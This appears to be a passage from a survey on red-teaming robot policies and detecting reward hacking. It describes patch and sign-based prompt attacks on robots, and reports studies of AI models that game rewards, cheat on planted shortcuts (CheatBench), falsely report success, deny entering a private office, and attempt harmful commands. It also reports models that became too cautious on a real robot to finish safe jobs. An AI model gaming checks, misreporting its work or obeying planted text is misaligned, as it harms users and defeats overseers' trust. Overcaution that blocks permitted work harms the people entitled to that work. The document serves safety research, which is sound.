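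An object placed at random usually has no effect because the arm never comes near it. RedVLA therefore uses recordings of normal runs to find where the gripper travels, grasps things and shakes back and forth. It puts the new object in one of these places and uses a stand-in policy to check that an accident is possible and that the task can still succeed.

The second stage adjusts the position to suit the actual victim. The program runs the policy once and finds the point x* where the gripper came closest to the object, or, if the aim is to make the robot grab it, the nearest point where the gripper closed. It then moves the object from its position p towards that point:

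p′ = p + α · (x* − p) / ‖x* − p‖

The fraction gives the direction of the move, and α gives the distance. If an arm passes to the left of a glass, the program moves the glass left. If the new position is physically impossible, for example because two objects overlap, the program halves α until the position is possible. It then runs the policy again, and stops as soon as the accident happens. The search adjusts only a position on a flat surface, so it needs few runs and no access to the network.

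RedVLA covers three kinds of unsafe event. The first happens in a single moment, such as a collision. The second is behaviour that becomes dangerous only when the robot repeats it more than a set number of times. The third requires two events in order, the first of which creates the danger. Within ten adjustments, the attacks' average success rate across six models was over 95% for single moments, 88.9% for repeated behaviour and 66.1% for ordered events.

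The rate ranged across the six models from 64.9% for OpenVLA to 95.5% for π0.5. OpenVLA is the weakest of the six at normal tasks, and Zhang and colleagues think this explains its low rate for ordered events, since a robot that gets stuck early never reaches the second event. A low accident rate can therefore mean that a model is bad at its tasks. In most of the unsafe runs, the robot either finished its task or handled at least one of the right objects, so its movements were not random.

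The constraint in the formula doesn't guarantee that a safe route existed, because a robot that breaks a glass while completing its task still satisfies it. Zhang and colleagues argue that moving one object leaves a harmless solution available. This is plausible for most scenes, but a recorded run that finished without an accident would prove it, as the solvability checks of Betten and colleagues do for their tests. Demonstrations without hazards also don't teach a policy to avoid them, so RedVLA may reveal gaps in the training data more than a hidden flaw in an otherwise safe robot.

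### Patches and printed words

An attacker can leave a printed pattern, called a patch, in view of a robot's camera. This doesn't require access to the camera feed, unlike the small numerical changes to every pixel that fool Atari agents. The Robot Report, a trade publication, describes an attack called VLAttack, in which a patch reduced a model's task success to zero, and another called FreezeVLA, in which one image made a robot stop responding to instructions. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, lists a more recent attack that uses a diffusion model to make patches look natural. Its developers tried it in simulation and on a real robot. Similar attacks target world-action models. *PASA-KV* (2026) describes one and reports trials in simulation and on a real tabletop arm.

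Text in the scene can work as an instruction because the same network processes the images and the user's words. UC Santa Cruz's *misleading text can hijack ai enabled robots* (2026) describes CHAI, which attacks drones and other machines with signs. It first uses generative AI to find the words the machine is most likely to follow, then adjusts the sign's position, colour and size. *Claude топит смартфоны, Gemini машет ножом. Будущее робототехники выглядит всё страшнее* (Antipov, 2026) describes a simulated test in which GPT-6.1 Sol read a message on a tablet and picked up a knife instead of the ketchup the user had asked for. Text red-teaming is useful for this one part of the scene because a person can read such a sign, unlike a patch.

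Attackers can also interfere with the sensor itself, for example by pointing a laser at a camera or ultrasound at a microphone. A tester who edits image files will miss laser attacks unless the edits reproduce the laser's effect on the camera.

### Refusing an order and moving safely

Testing whether a robot refuses harmful requests, as chatbots are trained to do, doesn't show whether it moves safely. A robot that refuses every dangerous order may still hit somebody while fetching a glass of water, because safe motion depends on what the arm does and what is near it. A robot can also carry out a command it has refused. According to The Robot Report, some robots in an attack called BadRobot refused a dangerous command aloud while their motion controllers carried it out.

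Robocurve, a company that evaluates AI models on real robots, published a test called RoboHarm in September 2026. Three models each controlled a two-armed robot and received five dangerous orders, including stabbing a baby doll and mixing bleach with ammonia, 20 times each. 凤凰网's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attempted the task in 97% of trials and succeeded in 62% of those attempts. Claude Fable 5.1 attempted the task in 80% of trials and refused in 20%. Downing's headline, *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (2026), gives Astra's figure as if it applied to all three models.

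According to *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026), there were only 22 explicit refusals in the 300 trials, and 20 of them came from Fable refusing the same task. Fable's 20% refusal rate therefore reflects one task it refused every time, not a general reluctance to do harm. The third model, MolmoAct2, a vision-language-action model built for robots, never refused but completed only 6% of the harmful tasks. Judged by harm done, it was the safest of the three because it was the least able, and its score would get worse if its developers improved only its motor skills.

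Refusals also depend on what the camera shows. In a later test, RoboSpoof, Robocurve gave five general-purpose models dangerous tasks on a real robot. The models saw clear images, blurred images, or images in which software had replaced the dangerous objects with harmless ones. Antipov (2026) reports in *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* that, in 900 trials, the models attempted 27% of the tasks with clear images, 88% with blurred images and 97% with images in which the objects had been replaced.

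The 97% is weak evidence about the models' judgement, because a model that sees an apple has no reason to refuse to stab it. The blurred images are a better test, because the models could have noticed that they couldn't tell what was in front of them and stopped. Gemini 4 Argon attempted 45% of the tasks with blurred images, and the other four attempted 97% to 100%. These figures count attempts, as judged by another AI model. They do not measure how often an accident would have followed, because the bottles were empty, the power was off, and nobody checked where the objects ended up.

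Many accidents begin with a harmless request. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the engineer George Pappas argues that a robot must recognise when its surroundings make a reasonable request dangerous. RoboRisk consists of 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real robot arm. In these tests, Claude Opus 5.5 served a pear to a user who had mentioned a pear allergy, and Gemini 4 Argon put several pills in a cup although the user had set a limit of one.

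*We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tested models by having them control a simulated delivery robot that also had a gun. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance, then continued the delivery. Three newer models never shot anyone. Nobody had asked the robot to do anything wrong, so a test that counted refusals would not have detected the shootings.

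Asking the model what it would do is not enough either. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first with written questions and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but when they controlled the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings, and the smallest, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates don't measure how often the models would fail in everyday use.

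RoboRisk also introduces LEASH, a safeguard in which a second model examines the order, each planned action, and the scene just before an irreversible step such as opening the gripper. With LEASH, four of the models caused no dangerous situations on the real arm and completed about 85% of the tasks. But LEASH can't make the arm carry out a sensible plan accurately, and Grok 4.7 still caused dangerous situations in 38% of tasks. It had trouble controlling the arm, which hit the table and its own camera.

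### Do robots notice their own failures?

A robot that has made a mistake can still prevent harm if it notices the mistake. In November 2026, *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues) tested this with 40 simulated tasks, each containing a hidden trap that makes the obvious action fail however often the robot repeats it. In one task, a lock opens only when the key turns anticlockwise. In another, a card lies so flat on a board that the gripper can't pick it up from above, so the robot has to slide it to the edge first.

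Xie and colleagues made three versions of each task and checked all 120 with two scripts. One script, written with knowledge of the trap, completed the task, which proves that a solution exists. The other used the standard approach and failed. The robot was not told whether it had succeeded until it declared that it had finished or ran out of time. After a failure, it could try again with its memory of earlier attempts intact, up to a total of three attempts.

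| Model | Succeeded on first attempt | Succeeded within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 47.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.7% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.5% | 20.0% |

Astra made and then repaired an error in 87% of its first-attempt successes, and it completed only about one task in 15 without any error. A pass-or-fail score would not show these errors or repairs.

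The best models mainly struggled to work out what had gone wrong, and made few further errors once Xie and colleagues told them the hidden cause. Weaker models also struggled to carry out the solution. Astra succeeded on its first attempt in 92% of tasks where the usual strategy was impossible, but in only 20% of tasks with deceptive shapes or transparent obstacles. Keeping the memory of a failed attempt worked better than starting afresh, so the improvement over three attempts was not just luck.

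The models seldom restored a completed step after a later action had undone it. They also often noticed something odd, explained it away and reported success, so a tester cannot rely on a robot's own report to judge whether it passed a test. More worryingly, Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that in 62 of 100 runs, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had.

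Vision-language-action and world-action models did worse. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned four such models on successful runs and tested them on 31 new versions of the tasks. The best model succeeded on its first attempt in only five (16%). Successful runs can teach a policy a new strategy, but they may contain few examples of recovering from mistakes.

### Simulated scenes and learned video

SABER, RedVLA, LEAF and much of the grounding study use LIBERO or scenes built from it, so anything that simulator leaves out is missing from all of those results. The policies Jiang and colleagues tested ignored the new request about as often on real robots as in simulation, which is the best reason to trust the simulator. That failure depends on which object the robot chooses, which a simulator can represent well. Failures that depend on how a cup slides or a cloth folds require more accurate physics.

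Tests with simulated people can also be misleading. In RoboRisk, some models easily did tasks near a virtual person but struggled with them on the real robot, where they became too cautious around people to finish even safe jobs. Robocurve's profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator warns that models that look strong in simulation can do much worse in the real world. Robocurve has a commercial interest in real-world testing, but its claim is consistent with the RoboRisk result.

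A tester could run a policy inside a learned video model instead of a simulator in which every object is modelled by hand. The video model predicts the images that follow from the current image and the robot's next movements. But it learns from recordings, and if most of them show tasks going well, it may predict a successful grasp where the real gripper would slip. Small errors can also grow over a long run because each predicted image becomes the input for the next. Some of LEAF's traps depend on friction or on how weight is distributed inside an object, which a camera can't show before the robot touches it. Without that information, the model is most likely to predict the ordinary case, in which the trap is absent.

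## How can testers tell that an agent is gaming its reward?

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to score highly in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game where players earn points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean good racing. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, yet it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

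A search for low reward would never find this fault, because a fuzzer that follows low rewards would discard every run that ended in the lagoon, and an adversary trained on the negative of the agent's score would be rewarded for keeping the boat out of it. The agent was reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward while doing worse at the intended task. The adversary that beat KataGo by passing early also exploited a scoring rule, but it wasn't reward hacking, because its trainers wanted it to win by any legal move.

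DeepMind (2020) explains the boat's behaviour as a side effect of reward shaping, the practice of paying an agent for steps towards a goal as well as for reaching it. Shaping cannot change which policy is best if each payment has the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ gives every state a score, such as the distance covered along the course. If we ignore the discount, a boat that circles back to where it started earns nothing, because every payment for moving forward cancels against a charge for moving back. CoastRunners pays for each target and never takes the points back, so circling is profitable.

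### When is a proxy safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

J is a policy's expected return, so switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy reward counts only the attic.

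| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |

Switching from the first policy to the second raises the robot's proxy reward by 1 and lowers the value to the owner by 1. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no pair of policies exists where switching raises the proxy reward but lowers the value to the owner, as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

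But the proxy becomes hackable if the robot may also act at random. A policy of always cleaning the attic and nothing else has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1. A policy of always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic nine times out of ten has a proxy return of 0.9 and a true return of 1.9. The proxy therefore ranks the first policy higher, even though the second has the higher true return.

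Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Each reward function therefore has one direction in which changing these frequencies raises the return fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward differ, some small change raises one return and lowers the other, and random policies make such small changes possible. Restricting the agent to policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy, or nearly deterministic, doesn't prevent this. If the agent is limited to a finite list of policies, however, some useful unhackable proxy always exists.

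Almost every practical reward is hackable by this definition, so a tester learns little from calling a reward hackable. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict, since it counts pairs of policies that training would never reach and losses too small to matter. A tester needs to know whether training is likely to reach a bad policy, and how bad that policy would be.

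### Stronger agents can do worse

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards, or proxies, for four simulated tasks: driving a few automated cars among human drivers, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others replaced a goal with a different concept, or measured the right thing in too small an area. The researchers trained agents on each proxy, using networks whose sizes differed by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, and scored them on the true reward.

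| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes, abruptly |
| Epidemic | Gives too little weight to health | No |
| Epidemic | Leaves out political cost | Yes, abruptly |
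| Riverraid | Penalises jerky movement too little | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of treatment cost | Yes, gradually |

The average-speed proxy shows how an abrupt change can happen. Smaller networks learned to merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones parked their car on the slip road. Suppose that 18 cars are on the motorway and two are waiting to join. If merging slows all 20 to 25 metres per second, the average is 25. If the two never move and the other 18 drive at 30, the average rises to 27, even though two cars never join the motorway. There is no intermediate behaviour between merging and refusing to merge, so testers who saw only the smaller networks would have had no warning.

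Besides network size, training time, precision of control and quality of information also affected the true reward. In Riverraid, where the proxy reward penalized jerky movement too little, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but with longer training it first rose and then fell. In one traffic task, Pan and colleagues rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps. With finer steps, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. In the epidemic task, testing more of the population gave the agent better information but slightly reduced the true reward. A developer who upgrades a robot's motors or cameras may therefore need to repeat the tests, even if the reward function stays the same.

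A positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward does not rule out gaming. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs of each policy, and it was usually positive even where hacking occurred.

They also tested whether software could pick out the problematic policies without seeing the true reward. Each detector received a trusted policy, usually a small network with acceptable results, and measured how differently an unknown policy would act in the same situations. A detector's score was the probability that it rated a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%.

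| Task and flaw | Average difference in actions | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Merging, weighting | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, area measured | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, average speed | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, weighting | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Both detectors scored below 60% on at least one task, and no single method was best throughout, so a tester with a new controller would not know in advance which detector to trust. The samples were also small. The epidemic task had six problematic policies and seven acceptable ones, or 42 pairs, so a score of 88.1% means the detector ordered 37 pairs correctly.

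### Proxies that hold only for ordinary behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as a model of human driving. The proxy must be correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy produces. For example, average speed is a sensible measure of traffic as long as people drive normally. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Unlike the definition by Skalse and colleagues, this one rules out absurd proxies and sets a threshold for harm.

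They tested it on three of the tasks from Pan and colleagues, on a language model, and on a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. The grid world's proxy reward also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The table shows true reward.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Trained on proxy but kept near base policy | Trained on true reward |
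|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

To produce the fourth column, Laidlaw and colleagues penalised policies for visiting situations that the base policy rarely reaches. They prove that, if r is the correlation under the base policy,

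true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations, and χ² measures how far the new policy's situations differ from the base policy's. Suppose r is 0.8 and the new policy spends all its time in situations that take up a fifth of the base policy's time. Then χ² is 4 and the square root is 1.2, so a rise of more than 1.2 standard deviations in the proxy guarantees a real improvement. If the new policy enters a situation that the base policy never reaches, the theorem guarantees nothing. The bound therefore gives testers a reason to look closely at any policy that scores well in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches.

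Comparing states works better than comparing actions. In the insulin task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes almost the same actions as the base policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. When Laidlaw and colleagues limited the difference in actions rather than in states, the best result was −73.4, slightly worse than the base policy. This may partly explain why the detectors Pan and colleagues tried, which compared actions, were unreliable.

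The results in the fourth column look somewhat better than they should, because each task's result comes from the best of several penalty types and strengths. Choosing the best required the true reward.

### Watching a second measure during training

Testers can check for gaming directly by continuing to train the agent on the proxy reward while tracking a measure that the training does not use. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of programs that judge robot behaviour, proposes a version of this test but does not report results for it. At each checkpoint, the tester scores the same runs with the program that supplied the training reward and with a panel of other programs that the policy has never trained on. A policy that has really improved should score higher on both.

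Success rate, an obvious second measure, can rise while the policy gets worse in another way. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates from camera images whether the robot has followed its instruction. Before this training, the arm opened the right drawer in 17.2% of runs and only the wrong one in 14.1%. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the reward came instead from the simulator's record of the drawers, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which was within the margin of error.

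The same thing happened when the researchers transferred the policies to a real arm without further training. In 120 trials per condition, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained with Robometer and 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's record. The success rate rose with both kinds of training, so a developer who watched only that rate would have approved the worse policies.

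Robometer had also passed the usual accuracy check, scoring a successful run above a failed one in 85% of comparisons. But in most of the failed runs the arm achieved little, which made the failure easy to recognise. When the arm had opened the wrong drawer in the failed run, the figure was 54%, close to chance.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula. Training of this kind usually penalises a policy for moving too far from its starting point. Under that penalty, the best policy makes each run τ more or less likely according to its reward r:

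π_new(τ) ∝ π_start(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)

A smaller β means stronger training. On average, Robometer scored successes at 0.64, wrong-drawer runs at 0.61 and all runs at 0.32, so the remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18. If every run had its group's average score and 1/β were 2, successes would rise from 17% to 30% of runs and wrong-drawer runs from 14% to 23%. Both groups would become more common and the low-scoring failures less common, although Robometer still scores successes slightly higher than wrong-drawer runs.

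A developer can therefore test a reward before training. The developer runs the starting policy, labels each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, scores all the runs with the proposed reward, and checks whether wrong-object failures score above the runs they could replace. This is a search for trajectories with a high proxy reward and a low true reward. The test gave the right answer in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and they had made seven of those predictions before training. In one, a stacking task, the share of runs in which the arm stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%, as predicted. The test needs between 120 and 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for a single round of training.

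But this method can find only failures that the starting policy already produces. The boat, for example, might not reach the lagoon in any early run. To find other failures, a tester could use the search methods developed for falls and collisions to maximise the gap between proxy and true reward.

### Rewards written by language models

Developers increasingly ask language models to write reward functions. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for grid puzzles and simulated robots. In one puzzle, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One reward gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward. As in the boat race, the agent learned to go in circles, and it solved the puzzle about 5% of the time. A hundred steps forward earned it 2 points, while this type of puzzle gives at most 1 for reaching the goal.

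Across ten repeats of this puzzle, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without shaping and 58.3% with a reward the language model wrote from a single request, but the results varied widely. After short trial runs, the researchers sent the model the results, warnings about likely faults and a request for a better reward. Success rose to 97.6%, close to the 100% achieved with a handwritten reward. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) also reports large variation and finds that the average candidate reward fails.

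One of the warnings was a reward-hacking alarm that went off when the average shaped reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. It detects the circling agent, but it also goes off when an agent is making real progress and has not yet learned to finish. On another puzzle, removing the alarm raised the success rate from 71% to 100%, though the comparison had only three repeats. The alarm also needs a clear definition of success, which running lacks, so Wang and colleagues switched it off for the simulated running and hopping robots.

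In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) built six detectors and tested them on Atari games, simulated robots and other tasks. On 2,156 runs that experts had labelled, about 78% of the alarms were correct and the detectors caught about 82% of the hacking. But several of the detectors compare the proxy reward with a true objective that five experts had agreed on in advance. A developer who already has such an objective can measure the problem directly, and the figures are weak evidence of how well the detectors would work where nobody has written one down.

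### Planting a flaw

A tester can avoid some of this difficulty by adding a loophole on purpose and recording whether the agent uses it. The tester knows where the loophole is, so a program can detect its use with certainty. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) does this in text games for language models.

Testers can also detect reward gaming in controllers by measuring true performance separately from the reward used in training. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) added a region to a robot-arm task where the arm could tamper with its own reward, as if by holding down a button. It also gave a simulated ant robot a bonus for corrupting a sensor. The paper used the reward before the bonus as its measure of true performance. An ordinary learning algorithm trained with the bonus did worse on this measure than one trained without it.

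The robot-arm task also shows how an agent can falsely pass a test that uses a planted flaw. The arm was very unlikely to find the region by random movement, and usually discovered it only when its target happened to be inside. An agent that passes because it never found the loophole may still exploit it after longer training. A tester should therefore check that the agent has visited the loophole and still prefers the intended task.

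Agents that work in text leave more evidence. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents difficult assignments and planted clues to forbidden shortcuts, such as a file containing a colleague's answers. Cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. In one log, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file with its next command. That log shows both the act and the agent's awareness that it was wrong, while a walking robot's log of joint angles and torques would show neither. Even with readable logs, Phan and colleagues warn that a low cheating rate shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted.

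### Changing the physics

A simulator contains loopholes that nobody put there on purpose. Some of the Riverraid agents that Pan and colleagues trained found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the clock kept running, so the agents collected reward for surviving without flying anywhere. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2020 hide-and-seek experiment in which the agents kept finding such bugs even after earlier ones were fixed. The seekers eventually learned to get around the hiders' forts by "surfing" on boxes, which the physics engine allowed by mistake.

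A tester can expose this kind of reliance by running the same policy in a slightly different simulation. Real walking should still work with a shorter time step or a different method of calculating contact forces, whereas a trick that depends on a numerical error may fail. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a tool for such comparisons, described in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*. It replays a recorded run exactly, then reruns it with one physics engine setting changed. It also flags any object that starts to move faster than contact with the robot or gravity can explain.

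A simulator's errors can make a policy look worse as well as better. Most of the errors found in one benchmark made policies look worse, because the simulator threw objects out of containers after the robot had put them in. One cause was a fixed threshold that made the physics engine report an overlap of about two centimetres between an object and a container wall that were not touching. Even the benchmark's own scripted demonstrations failed this way. Testers should examine surprising failures as carefully as surprising successes.

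Simulators that learn from recordings are especially easy to exploit. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) rebuilt such a simulator for the ANYmal robot from 10,000 recorded time steps, none of which contained a fall. Policies trained in some of the rebuilt versions fell in at most 0.2% of 512 runs in the learned simulator, but in all 80 runs in a conventional physics simulator. With no falls to learn from, the learned simulator wrongly predicted that some movements were safe, and the policies learned those movements during training.

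The states and commands in the failed policies' simulated runs were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of the original developers' policy, which was a warning sign. This fits the theory of Laidlaw and colleagues, since a reward or simulator is most likely to be wrong where it has no data.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also fail at its task even when its reward is correct. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved it to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

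Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent was rewarded only for getting the coin, but during training "go right" and "get the coin" produced the same behaviour. A tester can tell the two kinds of fault apart by checking the training reward on the bad run, which is high for the boat in the lagoon and low for the CoinRun agent that passes the coin. A search for low reward can therefore find a misgeneralised goal, but only if the tester thinks to move the coin. Fixing the boat required a better reward, while fixing the CoinRun agent required more varied levels. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result from spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level.

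Success rates can also hide this fault. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on the original levels collected the moved coin 59.13% of the time, but a baseline agent collected it 55.50% of the time because the coin is often on the way. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

Testers can separate cues that always appeared together in training. For example, an agent that runs to the right-hand wall may be heading for the wall or simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. However, the agent's value estimate was highest just in front of the wall, so a tester who inferred the agent's goal from that estimate would have been wrong.

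The researchers used the same approach in a maze where the reward was a yellow line. When they replaced it with a red line and a yellow gem, the agent went to the gem in 89% of cases, so it had mostly learned to seek the colour rather than the shape. In another game, agents used keys to open chests and earned rewards only for the chests. After training with few keys and many chests, the agents were tested with many keys and few chests. They collected all the keys first, including those they could not use.

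To separate the cues for a robot, a tester can ask for an object that the robot does not usually pick up, as Jiang and colleagues did with robot arms. The tester has to guess which cues might matter, and a controller with hundreds of numerical inputs may rely on a combination that the tester would not think to separate.

### Who measures the true goal?

Nearly all of these experiments depend on researchers knowing the true reward, which they wrote themselves. Outside such experiments, a developer who could write down the true reward would usually train the agent on it.

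People can also disagree about what the true reward should be. In the insulin task, Pan and colleagues treated treatment cost as the true goal and health risk as the flawed proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues used a version of the same simulator, but made patient health the true goal and used a proxy that put too much weight on the price of insulin. A policy that spends more to keep a patient healthier could count as reward hacking in the first study and as good treatment in the second. In the epidemic task, the larger networks imposed restrictions early, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, and their policy was a failure only because the true reward included political cost.

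A tester can often detect gaming without a complete statement of the goal by measuring one bad outcome that the reward may not penalize, such as opening the wrong drawer. A simulator can record which drawer moved. With a real robot, a person can watch the few hundred videos that Luo and colleagues' test requires, though not the thousands that training produces. This works for drawers because the mistake is visible, but it would work less well for a gait that slowly damages a motor.

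The second measure also has to fail in different ways from the reward. Luo and colleagues repeated the drawer experiment with another reward model, RoboReward-8B, and wrong-drawer failures again rose along with successes. On the starting policy's runs, RoboReward-8B gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average score, 0.95. If a developer had trained with Robometer and used RoboReward-8B as the independent check, it would probably have missed the wrong-drawer failures too.

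A good check can also stop working once it becomes part of training. *No Free Checker* notes that one type of failure detector has a statistical guarantee for a frozen policy, but the guarantee weakens if the policy then trains against the detector. Pan and colleagues make the same point about their own detectors. A developer who uses one check to improve a policy therefore needs a different one to test the result.

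## Does retraining on the failures found make a policy robust?

A developer who learns of a failure can train the policy on it. An adversary finds a way to make the policy fail, the developer continues the policy's training with that adversary present in some of the runs, and a tester attacks the new version. If p is the share of runs that include the adversary A, retraining adjusts the policy to maximise

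(1 − p) · (expected return in ordinary runs) + p · (expected return in runs with A)

Researchers have set p anywhere from 0.08% to 100%. At any of these values, the policy can do well by learning to withstand only A. Running A again shows whether the policy learned to do that, but a real attacker would search for a new weakness in the repaired policy, so the repair needs to be tested with a new adversary trained against that policy.

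Shi and colleagues retrained their simple walking controller on pushes from an adversary that could push the robot towards one side only. A second adversary, which could push either way, toppled the robot again, mostly by pushing it towards the other side.

### Three attempts to repair KataGo

Weaknesses in a Go policy should be relatively easy to fix, because KataGo is already far stronger than any human, an opponent can only make legal moves, and people can easily teach a novice to avoid the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*

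The first defence was the one KataGo's developers had adopted. In December 2022, they began starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from handwritten positions that contain rings, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more kinds of ring. The original cyclic adversary then stopped winning. But when the researchers trained it further against the defended program, using 8% as much computing power as the defence had used, its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. They don't give the search budget for the 92% figure, and the win rates were lower at 4,096 visits.

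For the second defence, the researchers themselves ran nine rounds of attack and retraining, starting from the network that the original adversary had beaten. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the researchers trained a new adversary against the retrained network. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board step by step, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

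The table shows how well new adversaries performed against each version. The last column compares the total computing power used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it was built from, with that used to train the victim.

| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's share of victim's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
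| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
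| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The gift attack is a new kind of failure that doesn't involve a ring. KataGo needlessly offers two stones, which the adversary captures. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier position. As a result, a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden for this reason, and the gift would have gained KataGo nothing even without the rule. KataGo's developer found that older networks also misjudged these positions, so the weakness had probably been there for some time.

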